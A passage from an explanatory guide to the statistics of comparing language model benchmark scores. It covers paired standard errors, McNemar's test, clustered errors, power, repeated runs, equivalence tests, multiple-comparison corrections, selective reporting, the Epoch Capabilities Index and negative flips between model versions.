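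Keller and colleagues also fitted a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each language model's ability and each item's difficulty together. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but it required more assumptions about the data.

The same method can separate noise between runs from noise between items. A group of models averaged about 83% both on Formal Fallacies, the valid-or-invalid task, and on Penguins in a Table, a BIG-Bench Hard task about simple tables. On Formal Fallacies, the models changed their answers to the same item more often from run to run, and the items differed less from one another. A tester who can make only a limited number of runs would therefore gain more from repeating Formal Fallacies than Penguins in a Table.

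### The standard error of a score

The standard error is the typical size of the chance deviation in a measured score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from a very large population of possible questions. This is a convenient fiction, since authors choose their questions rather than drawing them from a hat, but some such assumption is necessary for any claim beyond the test. For items scored right or wrong, the formula is

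standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of items)

The old version's 86% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 500), or 1.55 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 83.0% to 89.0%. The new version's 88% has a standard error of 1.45 points and an interval from 85.2% to 90.8%. If many testers each drew their own 500 items and calculated a 95% interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

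If the two scores came from separate sets of items, the standard error of the gain would combine both:

unpaired standard error = √(old standard error² + new standard error²)

This comes to 2.13 points, so the 95% interval for the gain runs from −2.2 to 6.2 points. The new version might therefore be worse than the old one.

### Comparing the versions item by item

The unpaired formula does not account for both versions answering the same items. An unusually hard set of 500 would have lowered both scores and left the gain about the same. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, which uses the difference between the two versions' scores on each item. In the example, the difference is +1 on the 30 items that only the new version got right, −1 on the 20 that only the old version got right, and 0 on the other 450. The 50 items that exactly one version got right are called discordant.

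paired standard error = √((share of discordant items − gain²) ÷ number of items)

With 10% of the items discordant and a gain of 0.02, the standard error is √(0.0996 ÷ 500), or 1.41 points. The interval narrows to between −0.8 and 4.8 points. It still includes zero, so a tester can't rule out that the versions are equally good.

McNemar's test leads to the same conclusion. It ignores the 450 items on which the versions agree, since they contain no evidence about which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the 50 discordant items would be like a coin toss, so the test calculates how often 50 tosses would split 30 to 20 or more unevenly. The exact form of the test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1, calculates this probability from the binomial distribution. The chance of 30 or more heads is 10.1%, and the chance of 20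 or fewer is the same, so the p-value is about 0.20, which is above the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

The same ten-item gain is far stronger evidence if there are only ten discordant items and the new version answers all of them correctly. Ten fair coin tosses all land the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.002.

| Only new version right | Only old version right | 95% interval for the gain | Exact McNemar p |
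|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.8 to 3.2 points | 0.002 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.3 to 3.7 points | 0.04 |
| 30 | 20 | −0.8 to 4.8 points | 0.20 |
| 55 | 45 | −1.9 to 5.9 points | 0.37 |

Every row describes a rise from 86% to 88% on 500 items.

Developers could show readers which row applies without publishing any questions. Miller suggests reporting the gain, its paired standard error and the correlation between the two models' results. In the example, the correlation is 0.56, and anyone who knows it can get from the two ordinary standard errors to the paired one:

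paired standard error = √(old² + new² − 2 × old × new × correlation)

where "old" and "new" are the versions' standard errors.

### Items that share a passage

All these formulas assume that the items are independent, but often they aren't. A benchmark might follow the museum passage with five conclusions about who staffed the ticket desk, and a model that misreads the passage could get all five wrong.

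Suppose the 500 items consist of 100 passages with five conclusions each. On six passages, only the new version classifies all five conclusions correctly, and the old version gets all five wrong. On four passages the results are reversed, and the versions agree everywhere else. The item counts are still 30 and 20, but the evidence is six passages against four. An exact test on passages gives p = 0.75.

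Miller's clustered standard error handles less extreme cases, where items in a group resemble each other only somewhat. For each item, subtract the average gain from the item's difference. Add up the results within each group, and call the total for the group T. Then:

clustered paired standard error = √(sum of T² over all groups) ÷ number of items

In the example, the standard error is 3.2 points instead of 1.4, and the interval runs from −4.2 to 8.2. If items in a group had nothing in common, the formula would give about the same answer as the ordinary one.

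Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for single scores of Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, which has many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which translates each mathematics problem into several languages. It was 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, a reading exam with only three or four questions per passage. An analyst who ignored the grouping on DROP would report a confidence interval about a third as wide as it should be.

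### How many items a two-point gain needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size. Testers usually aim for 80%. For the gain to be significant, the measured figure has to be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gain must lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, which makes 2.80 in all. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, this can be turned into a sample size:

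items needed = 2.80² × (share of discordant items − gain²) ÷ gain²

Detecting a two-point gain takes about 1,950 items (7.84 × 0.0996 ÷ 0.0004) if 10% of them are discordant, or about 970 if 5% are. An unpaired comparison would need about 4,400 items for each version.

If the new version really is two points better, the 500-item benchmark has only about a 29% chance of showing it. A measured gain must be about 2.8 points or more to be statistically significant, so the benchmark detects a true two-point gain only when chance exaggerates it. Anyone who publishes only the significant results will therefore overstate progress, even if the calculations are correct.

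Solving the formula for the gain gives the smallest gain that a benchmark can reliably detect. With 10% discordant items, that is about 6.3 points on the 198 items of GPQA Diamond, 4.0 points on 500 items and 0.8 points on the 12,032 items of MMLU-Pro. Leading models now score so high on GPQA Diamond that discordant items seldom reach 10%. Fewer discordant items make smaller gains detectable, but even at 5% the smallest detectable gain is 4.5 points.

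*PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for sorting requests in twelve languages, publishes this calculation for its own 322 items. Its top five systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of the items. At a stricter significance level of 0.01, the smallest detectable difference is 3.6 points, but the largest gap among the five is 2.8. The paper also does not rank systems on single languages, which have about 26 items each. More benchmarks should publish this calculation, since it takes only a few lines and keeps readers from arguing over differences too small for the test to detect.

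### Running each item several times

Running the existing questions again is much easier than writing 1,500 more good ones. How much rerunning them helps depends on how much of the uncertainty is run-to-run noise. Miller set out the theory in 2024 but gave little data. Wang, a researcher at Meta, supplied the data in December 2025 in a study, later revised, that covers more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks.

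For most benchmarks, Wang found, the variance of the difference between two models of similar accuracy p follows a simple rule of thumb:

variance of the paired difference on one item ≈ p × (1 − p)

This is half of what two unrelated sets of answers would produce, so the standard error of a gain is about the same as that of one score. In the 500-item example, this rule gives a standard error of 1.50 points at 87%. That is close to the true paired figure of 1.41, so the invented figure of 50 discordant items is realistic.

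The rule works because models of a given strength are almost certain to get many items right and others wrong, with relatively few items in between. The Beta distribution Wang fitted to this pattern implies that two equally good models will disagree on a share p × (1 − p) of the items.

Readers can use the rule when a developer publishes only two percentages. At about 94% on 198 items, the standard error of a gain is roughly 1.7 points, so a difference must reach about 3.3 points to be significant. The rule fails when models score near the guessing rate on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, because their answers differ more at that level. Wang mentions a few other exceptions.

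Wang also found that run-to-run noise usually exceeds item noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, each model answered every problem about 1,000 times, and the item standard error was typically less than half the run-to-run standard error. This makes sense because language models learn from similar data and do poorly on the same questions, so most of the item noise cancels out in a paired comparison, but the randomness in each model's answers doesn't.

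The effect on what a test can detect is large. Wang's illustration is HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 items, for two models that score about 50%:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
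| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging each help a little alone but much more together, because they remove different kinds of noise. These differences would only just reach significance, so a true difference must be about 40% larger to be detected with 80% power.

The same approach could settle the 500-item comparison. Suppose run-to-run noise makes up 80% of the paired variance, about the same share as on MATH500, and the average gain stays at two points as the tester adds runs.

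| Runs of each item | Standard error of the gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 points | −0.8 to 4.8 points |
| 5 | 0.8 points | 0.3 to 3.7 points |
| 10 | 0.7 points | 0.5 to 3.5 points |
| No limit | 0.6 points | 0.8 to 3.2 points |

Five runs are enough to rule out a gain of zero, and further runs add little. In practice, the measured gain would also change with more runs, perhaps moving toward zero.

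The tester must average the runs for each item before calculating the standard error. Treating ten runs of 500 items as 5,000 independent items would make the interval far too narrow, because each run repeats the same questions.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce run-to-run noise. On a true-or-false test where the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0% to 100% across the items, setting the temperature to zero turns every chance above 50% into a certain success and every chance below 50% into a certain failure. This removes the run-to-run noise but triples the item variance from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance for a single run is no smaller than before. Averaging over repeated runs can't reduce item variance. Wang saw the same shift in data from CRUXEval, a programming benchmark. Item noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and run-to-run noise was larger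 at 0.8, while the total barely changed.

Lowering the temperature can also change the score. If the chances of success in Miller's example range from one third to 100%, average accuracy rises from 67% to 75% when the temperature drops to zero.

### What averaging can't remove

Even unlimited runs on the same 500 questions would narrow the interval in the table only to 0.8 to 3.2 points, because the result would still depend on those questions. Narrowing it further requires new questions. Running 2,500 questions once each would give as narrow an interval as running the original 500 infinitely many times.

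The spread between runs is a poor error bar on its own because it leaves out item noise, the variation that comes from the choice of questions. A tester who runs a benchmark five times and reports "88.0% ± 0.3" has measured only how steady the model is on those questions, and the item noise might be several times larger. Wang criticizes a recent benchmark of programming agents for calculating its confidence intervals this way.

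Averaging over repeated runs doesn't correct biases. Wrong labels in the answer key, leaked questions or a prompt that suits one version will shift the score of every run in the same direction, and more runs only make the biased figure look more precise.

The average is also limited because it measures only how often a single answer is right. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of answering each item correctly and another has 90%. The 30-point gap matters to a user who asks once, but a user who asks many times and takes the most common answer will get nearly everything right with either model. Wang therefore recommends averaging for most controlled experiments, but warns against relying on it when users would combine several answers or can check them.

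With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. If one model has a 60% chance of answering each item correctly and another has 61%, enough repetition will show that the second is better. A significance test does not show whether a difference of one percentage point is large enough to matter.

### Tests with fewer than a few hundred items

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many benchmarks are too small for this. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items for models whose true accuracy they knew, and counted how often the usual 95% interval missed it. With 100 items, the interval missed 7.5% of the time instead of the expected 5%, and it missed more often with fewer items.

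The usual formula for the standard error also fails when accuracy is near 100%. If a model gets all 20 items right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the model's true accuracy could be lower.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for a single score. One is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the accuracy, n is the number of items and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The Wilson interval is centered slightly closer to 50% than p is, and it never goes above 100%. The other option is a Bayesian interval, which treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely at first and then updates on the results. After c correct answers and w wrong ones, the accuracy follows a Beta(c + 1, w + 1) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of it. Standard software calculates both intervals in a line or two of code.

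| Correct answers | Usual formula | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.9% to 99.9% |
| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 76.2% to 98.8% |
| 188 of 198 | 91.9% to 98.0% | 91.0% to 97.2% | 91.0% to 97.2% |

The last row is for a test the size of GPQA Diamond, with a score near the current top. The usual interval is almost a percentage point too high at both ends, because a test with only ten errors effectively behaves like a small sample. For the old version's score of 430 out of 500, the Wilson interval is 82.7% to 88.8%, and the choice of formula hardly matters.

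For two models tested on the same items, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval that accounts for the pairing. A simpler one that ignores the pairing is a reasonable substitute, though usually wider. The usual paired interval did badly in their small simulated tests, and so did the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results thousands of times. When items were grouped, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave correct coverage at every test size. They also prefer a Bayesian interval for F1, which has the same problem and isn't a simple average of item scores.

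These simulations somewhat favored the Bayesian methods because the researchers drew the true accuracies evenly from 0% to 100%, which is exactly what the Bayesian interval for a single score assumes. Real benchmark scores cluster near the top. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the simulations with other distributions and found that the Bayesian coverage generally didn't fall below that of the usual method, so the advice seems sound even if the size of the advantage is uncertain. The exact McNemar test doesn't depend on a bell curve, so it's a safe choice for a small paired test when the only question is whether there is a difference.

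Bowyer and colleagues deliberately don't say how many items a benchmark needs before the usual formula is safe to use. Miller's advice is compatible with theirs on large benchmarks, where all the intervals are nearly the same. Since the alternatives to that formula take no extra work, it's easiest to use them for every test with fewer than a few hundred items and for every score close to 100%.

### Misleading error bars

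Overlapping error bars do not rule out a real difference between two versions, though many readers assume they do. Each bar describes one version's score and contains no information about how often the versions agree. In the 500-item example, the 95% intervals are 83.0% to 89.0% and 85.2% to 90.8%, which overlap for most of their length. They would overlap just as much if there were only ten discordant items and the new version had won them all, which gives p = 0.002.

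Whether two versions' confidence intervals overlap is a poor guide to whether their scores differ, even when the scores are unpaired. Arawjo (2026) notes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that when two 95% intervals just touch, p is about 0.006, so intervals that overlap slightly can still indicate a significant difference. A better test is to calculate a confidence interval for the gain itself and see whether it includes zero.

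Bars that are too short cause the opposite mistake. Arawjo found that when AI companies print error bars, they mostly draw them one standard error each way, often without a label. Such a bar covers the true value about 68% of the time, but readers tend to treat it as almost certain to do so. When two one-standard-error bars just touch, p is about 0.16 in an unpaired comparison, which is weak evidence of a difference. A reader who sees "± 1.5" beside a score should check how it is defined and roughly double it if it is a standard error.

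Testing many pairs of models at once creates a further problem, because some differences will look significant by luck alone.

### Showing that two versions are equal

The 500-item test doesn't show a significant difference between the versions (p = 0.20), but this doesn't mean that they perform equally well. The paired interval runs from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 4.8, which many users would welcome. A small test will nearly always fail to detect a small difference, even when one exists. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes this point about 200-item tests, on which a report of "no significant difference" establishes very little.

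A claim that two versions perform equally well needs its own test. No test can prove that they are exactly equal, but an equivalence test can show that any difference is too small to matter. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter to the user in practice. The margin has to be based on how the model will be used, not on the results, because choosing it after seeing them would let almost any pair of versions pass. A company that would need a three-point gain to justify rewriting its prompts could set the margin at three points.

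The tester then tries to reject two hypotheses, that the new version is better by at least the margin and that it is worse by at least the margin. Each gets a one-sided test at the 5% level. The procedure amounts to calculating a 90% interval for the gain and checking whether all of it lies inside the margin:

gain ± 1.645 × paired standard error

In the 500-item example, the interval is 2.0 ± 2.3, or −0.3 to 4.3 points. It extends past the three-point equivalence margin, so the test doesn't show that the versions are equivalent. It also includes zero, so the difference isn't significant. The correct conclusion to report is that the test was too small to decide.

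A larger test can show that two versions perform about equally well. Suppose both are tested on the same 5,000 items, and only the new one is right on 255 and only the old one on 245. The gain is 0.2 points with a standard error of 0.45, and the 90% interval runs from −0.5 to 0.9, so the versions are equivalent within a margin of three points, and even within a margin of one.

Showing that two versions are equivalent within a narrower margin takes many more items. If the versions have the same true accuracy and disagree on 10% of the items, a tester needs about 2,100 items for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within two percentage points, and about 8,600 for one point.

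Someone replacing a version that is about to be withdrawn may need only half of this test, because they only need to know that the new version isn't noticeably worse. With a margin of one point, the tester checks whether the lower end of the 90% interval is above −1. In the 500-item example it is −0.3, so the new version passes. The tester couldn't conclude from these data that the new version is better, but can conclude, at the usual 5% level, that switching wouldn't lower accuracy by one point or more on questions like these.

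## Ranking many models and combining many benchmarks

Ten models form 45 pairs. At the usual 5% significance level, each pair of equally good models has a 5% chance of looking different. If all ten were equally good, someone who tested every pair would find 2.25 false differences on average.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. At least one of the six pairwise tests was significant in 19.2% of 2,000 simulations. The rate would have been 26.5% if the tests had been independent, but each model takes part in three of them, so one lucky score tends to produce several false differences at once.

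### Correcting for the number of comparisons

The usual remedy is to run an overall test of whether the scores in the table vary more than chance would explain, and then to test which pairs differ, correcting for multiple comparisons.

Suppose models A, B, C and D score 90.0%, 89.0%, 86.2% and 85.4% on the same 500 items, and the paired standard error is 1.4 points for every pair. If the four were equally good, the variance of their scores would average 1.4² ÷ 2, or 0.98. The actual variance is 4.84 (the sum of the squared distances from the mean, divided by three). The ratio of the actual variance to the expected one, F, is about 4.9. Chance alone would produce a ratio that high only about 0.2% of the time, so the models probably aren't all equally good.

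Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, so each of the six pairs needs a p-value of 0.0083 or less. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 6, the next with 0.05 ÷ 5 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

| Pair | Gap | p-value | Holm's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 4.6 points | 0.001 | 0.0083 |
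| A and C | 3.8 points | 0.007 | 0.0100 |
| B and D | 3.6 points | 0.010 | 0.0125 |
| B and C | 2.8 points | 0.046 | 0.0167 |
| A and B | 1.0 points | 0.48 | not reached |
| C and D | 0.8 points | 0.57 | not reached |

Four pairs look different without correction, two with Bonferroni and three with Holm. Both methods keep the chance of even one false difference in the whole table to 5% or less. Holm's method never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni's, so Bonferroni's main advantage is that it's easier to do by hand. In the simulation by Mandujano Reyes, Bonferroni correction cut the rate of false alarms from 19.2% to 4.2%, and the overall test's rate was 5.2%.

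Correction also makes real differences harder to detect. With nine models and 36 pairs, a gap has to reach about 3.2 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to pass Bonferroni's limit. In this example, that means 4.5 points instead of 2.7.

A customer who decided beforehand to compare only GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 makes one comparison and doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, however many other models the table lists. Someone who scans the table for an interesting gap has in effect made every comparison the table allows, including the ones they don't mention.

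### Neighboring ranks in real tables

Mandujano Reyes also compared six freely downloadable models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro items, where their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. The overall test gave strong evidence of some difference among the models (p = 0.0005). Five of the 15 pairs looked different before correction for multiple comparisons, and three still did after either the Bonferroni or the Holm correction.

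One of those three was borderline. Mistral-7B-v0.1 beat Yi-6B by 3.8 points, but a second reasonable analysis gave a p-value of 0.0034, just above the significance threshold of 0.0033. A ranking that depends on which analysis is chosen isn't secure. These were small, old models, so the study can't show how often this happens among current commercial ones.

Larger tests help, but they don't remove the problem. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalyzed a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. The models ranged from Llama 3 8B at 69.4% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 89.9%. After Holm correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighboring ranks were not significant:

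- GPT-3.5 Turbo led Llama 3 8B by 1.3 points.
- Llama 3 70B led Nemotron-4 340B by 1.0 points.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 0.8 points.

All eight gaps would have passed an uncorrected test. The three that failed the corrected test did so narrowly, with a corrected p-value of 0.065. Chandrahas had only the overall scores and so had to treat the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. A paired test would probably be more sensitive, so three is best read as an upper limit on the number of gaps that fail. The reanalysis also accepts the published scores as given, although the original table doesn't show whether they all came from the same harness.

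### The best of several attempts

A developer who tests many candidates and reports the highest score will overstate that candidate's accuracy, even without meaning to mislead anyone. Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different points in its training, and tests them all on the same 500 items. Each checkpoint would answer 86% of similar questions correctly. The standard error of the difference between any two scores is again 1.4 points.

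The best of the ten will score about 1.5 points above their average. If the old version's true accuracy is also 86% and the developer tests it once, the announced gain will average 1.5 points even though there is no real gain. The excess would be about 1.2 points with five checkpoints and 1.8 with twenty. The stronger guessing baseline corrects for this effect among random guessers, but it also occurs among good models.

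Picking the highest-scoring candidate is sensible, since it may be better than the others. But its score on the items used to choose it tends to be too high. The developer can get a fair estimate of its performance by testing it again on new items.

The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models without an answer key. People read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that a few companies had tested many private variants there before deciding which to make public. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

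LMArena, which runs the site, replied that it publishes scores only for models that companies release, so a company can't simply report the highest score it saw in testing. It also objected that the researchers' simulation treated the variants as equally good.

LMArena is right that choosing among variants that really differ can produce a better model. The published score is also inflated if it includes the votes used to make that choice, but votes cast afterward wouldn't have this bias. Public benchmarks with answer keys are probably more prone to it, because a developer can run them privately as often as it likes and outsiders can't count the attempts.

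### Which benchmarks appear in a launch table

Choosing among benchmarks has the same effect as choosing among checkpoints. Suppose two equally good versions are tested on 20 separate benchmarks, and the gain on each has a standard error of 1.4 points. The new version will come out ahead on about ten of them by chance. If the developer reports only the five largest gains, their average will be about 1.7 points.

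The survey of 52 benchmarks found that developers also drop tests that have become too easy, so a missing benchmark doesn't prove that a company is hiding something. But a selection can mislead. OpenAI's August announcement, for example, left out the two sets of prompts on which GPT-5.6 Luna had improved least.

A reader can compare the new version's launch table with the previous one to see which benchmarks were dropped, then look for the new version's scores on those benchmarks from an independent tester. Epoch AI acknowledges that the developer-reported scores it collects may be cherry-picked. To reduce this bias, it adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which appear regardless of the outcome.

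### Adding up small gains

Small gains on several benchmarks can be convincing together even if none is significant alone. Suppose a new version gains two points on each of five unrelated 500-item benchmarks, and each gain has a standard error of 1.4 points. The average gain is still two points, but its standard error is 1.4 ÷ √5, or 0.63. The 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points, which excludes zero.

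If a table gives no standard errors, a reader can still count how many of the differences are positive. Five out of five differences would have the same sign by chance with probability 2 × (1/2)^5, or about 6%. For eight out of eight, the probability is 0.8%. This method ignores the size of each difference, so it misses some real improvements.

Both calculations assume that the benchmarks are independent. A gain on GPQA and another on its Diamond subset are partly the same evidence. MMLU-Pro took many of its questions from MMLU. For k benchmarks with equal standard errors, if r is the correlation between the chance errors in any two gains, then

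standard error of the average = single standard error × √((1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k)

With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 1.08 points and the interval runs from −0.1 to 4.1. If all five benchmarks had the same items, the standard error would be 1.4 points, the same as for a single benchmark.

Benchmarks with no items in common may still share a bias. If a new version scores higher on five benchmarks because the same prompt suits it better on each, the consistent gains don't show better reasoning. Gains on five mathematics benchmarks may also be good evidence of progress in mathematics but very little evidence of progress in law.

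The benchmarks must not have been chosen for their results. In the earlier example, the two versions are equally good, but the five largest of the 20 gains average 1.7 points. A reader who treated those five as an unselected set would calculate a p-value of about 0.007.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

Average scores are hard to compare when models have taken different tests, as is usually the case over several years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to solve this. It uses the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which is similar to item response theory, a method for comparing students who sat different exams. If an old model took tests 1 and 2 and a new model took tests 2 and 3, test 2 links their results.

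Each model gets one number for capability. Each benchmark gets one for difficulty and one for slope. The equation in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes as capability moves away from that point. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes:

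| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points from a score of 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI better separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML remains useful over a wider range of capability. Near 0% or 100%, even a large difference in capability changes the score very little, which is how the equation represents saturation.

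A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark scores, without using release dates or computing power. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, and publishes a 90% interval with each estimate. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI says that when the index started, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by the research group METR.

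### Reading the gap between two versions

The index data that Epoch AI used on September 1, 2026 include these four GPT versions:

| | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 151.7 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 154.6 to 158.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 156.4 to 161.5 |

GPT-5.5 is 2.2 points ahead of GPT-5.4. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, the 90% interval for the gap would run from about −1 to 5, so GPT-5.5 is probably ahead, but the difference could be due to error. GPT-5.2 is 3.7 points ahead of GPT-5.1, and the same calculation gives an interval from about 1.6 to 5.7. That is fairly good evidence that GPT-5.2 did better overall on the benchmarks that Epoch AI collected.

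The errors probably aren't independent, because two versions from the same family are often tested on the same benchmarks, and a wrong estimate of a benchmark's difficulty would affect the estimates for both. The true interval for a gap may therefore be narrower than these. Epoch AI changed its statistical method in November, and Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, say the new one allows direct comparisons between models. It produces thousands of plausible sets of estimates, so an analyst can count in how many of them GPT-5.5 ranks above GPT-5.4.

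By the same equation, a 2.2-point increase in capability, from 156.5 to 158.7, should raise a model's score from about 91% to 94% on ARC-AGI and from 71% to 74% on WeirdML. These figures are approximate because the slopes come from the newer method and the capabilities from the older one.

Very small leads can reverse when the data change. In the September table, Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by 162.5 to 161.7. In another Epoch AI table, apparently from earlier in the summer, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 161.3 to 161.0. Because the program estimates everything together, adding a benchmark or model can change the scores of models that nobody has retested.

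### Objections to a single scale

A single overall score doesn't show how a model's performance varies between kinds of work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trails it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering index. A programmer who chose by the general index would pick the model with the lower score for programming. Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity partly address this problem, but they are based on fewer benchmarks.

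A single capability scale fits people even less well than it fits models. Most people find abstract puzzles like those in ARC-AGI easy and GPQA's science questions nearly impossible, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. No single scale can fit both patterns, because it would put the benchmarks in the same order of difficulty for people and models.

Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. An analyst could stretch the top of the scale, bend the curves of the harder benchmarks to match, and predict exactly the same benchmark scores. Those scores alone therefore can't show whether two ten-point gains represent equal progress. This problem affects the ranking of the models much less, because stretching the scale doesn't change their order.

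Perfect scores cause a related problem, because a score of exactly 100% on an S-shaped curve would correspond to infinite capability. The program therefore replaces 100% with 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9% corresponds to a capability about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, compared with 22 points for 99%. The cutoff is a matter of judgment, and *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) argues that it affects the results.

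The index also can't show whether a new version is better at equal reasoning effort or equal cost. The Epoch AI table lists GPT-5.2 at low, medium, high and extra-high effort, and gives all four an ECI of 153.75. Another index may give a different result. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both score 53 at maximum effort.

Developers can also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which would raise the index without a matching rise in general ability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of freely downloadable models do this more aggressively, so the index may understate how far those models lag behind commercial ones.

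Even an accurate summary of benchmark scores may be a poor guide to how well a model does useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

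## Questions gained and lost between versions

In the 500-item example, the new version leads by ten items because it gained 30 and lost 20. The lost items, which the old version answered correctly and the new version answers wrongly, are called negative flips.

Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of items the old version got right. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) divides by the total number of items. Churn counts changes in both directions, so it covers the same 50 discordant items that McNemar's test uses.

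Echterhoff and colleagues also propose a stricter count for multiple-choice tests. It includes every item on which the new version is wrong and gives a different answer from the old one, even if the old answer was also wrong. For example, if the two versions choose different wrong options on 15 of the 40 items that both get wrong, those 15 items are included.

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
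| Negative flips, share of the old version's correct answers | 20 ÷ 430 | 4.7% |
| Negative flips, share of all items | 20 ÷ 500 | 4.0% |
| Negative flips plus changed wrong answers | 35 ÷ 500 | 7.0% |
| Churn | 50 ÷ 500 | 10.0% |

The argument for the stricter count is that people learn what mistakes a model makes and work around them, so a new kind of mistake can surprise them. This makes sense when a person reads the answers, but much less when a program uses them and only correctness matters.

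The choice of denominator can matter a lot. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade from 0 to 3 how well a passage answers a search query, and compared the results with human grades. They report that GPT-5 Mini lost 28.0% of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades. The figure makes sense as a share of all the grades, in which case GPT-5 Mini lost nearly half of what GPT-4o Mini had got right. It can't be a share of the correct grades, as worded, because GPT-4o Mini's accuracy was 56% on one set of queries and 60% on the other. Losing 28% of its correct grades would lower accuracy by at most 17 points, but accuracy fell by 20 and 22 points.

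The prompt stayed the same in that comparison. Yu and colleagues also used a different grading method, based on a list of questions that a good passage should answer. With that method, the same change of model raised accuracy on both sets but still lost 11.5% of the grades. The smallest loss they found with the first method was 2.3%, between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

### GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024

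Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft looked for losses of this kind in an earlier generation of commercial models. *EUREKA* compared Claude 3 Opus with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two GPT-4 versions with GPT-4o. One of its tests was MMMU, a set of mostly multiple-choice questions about images in six broad disciplines.

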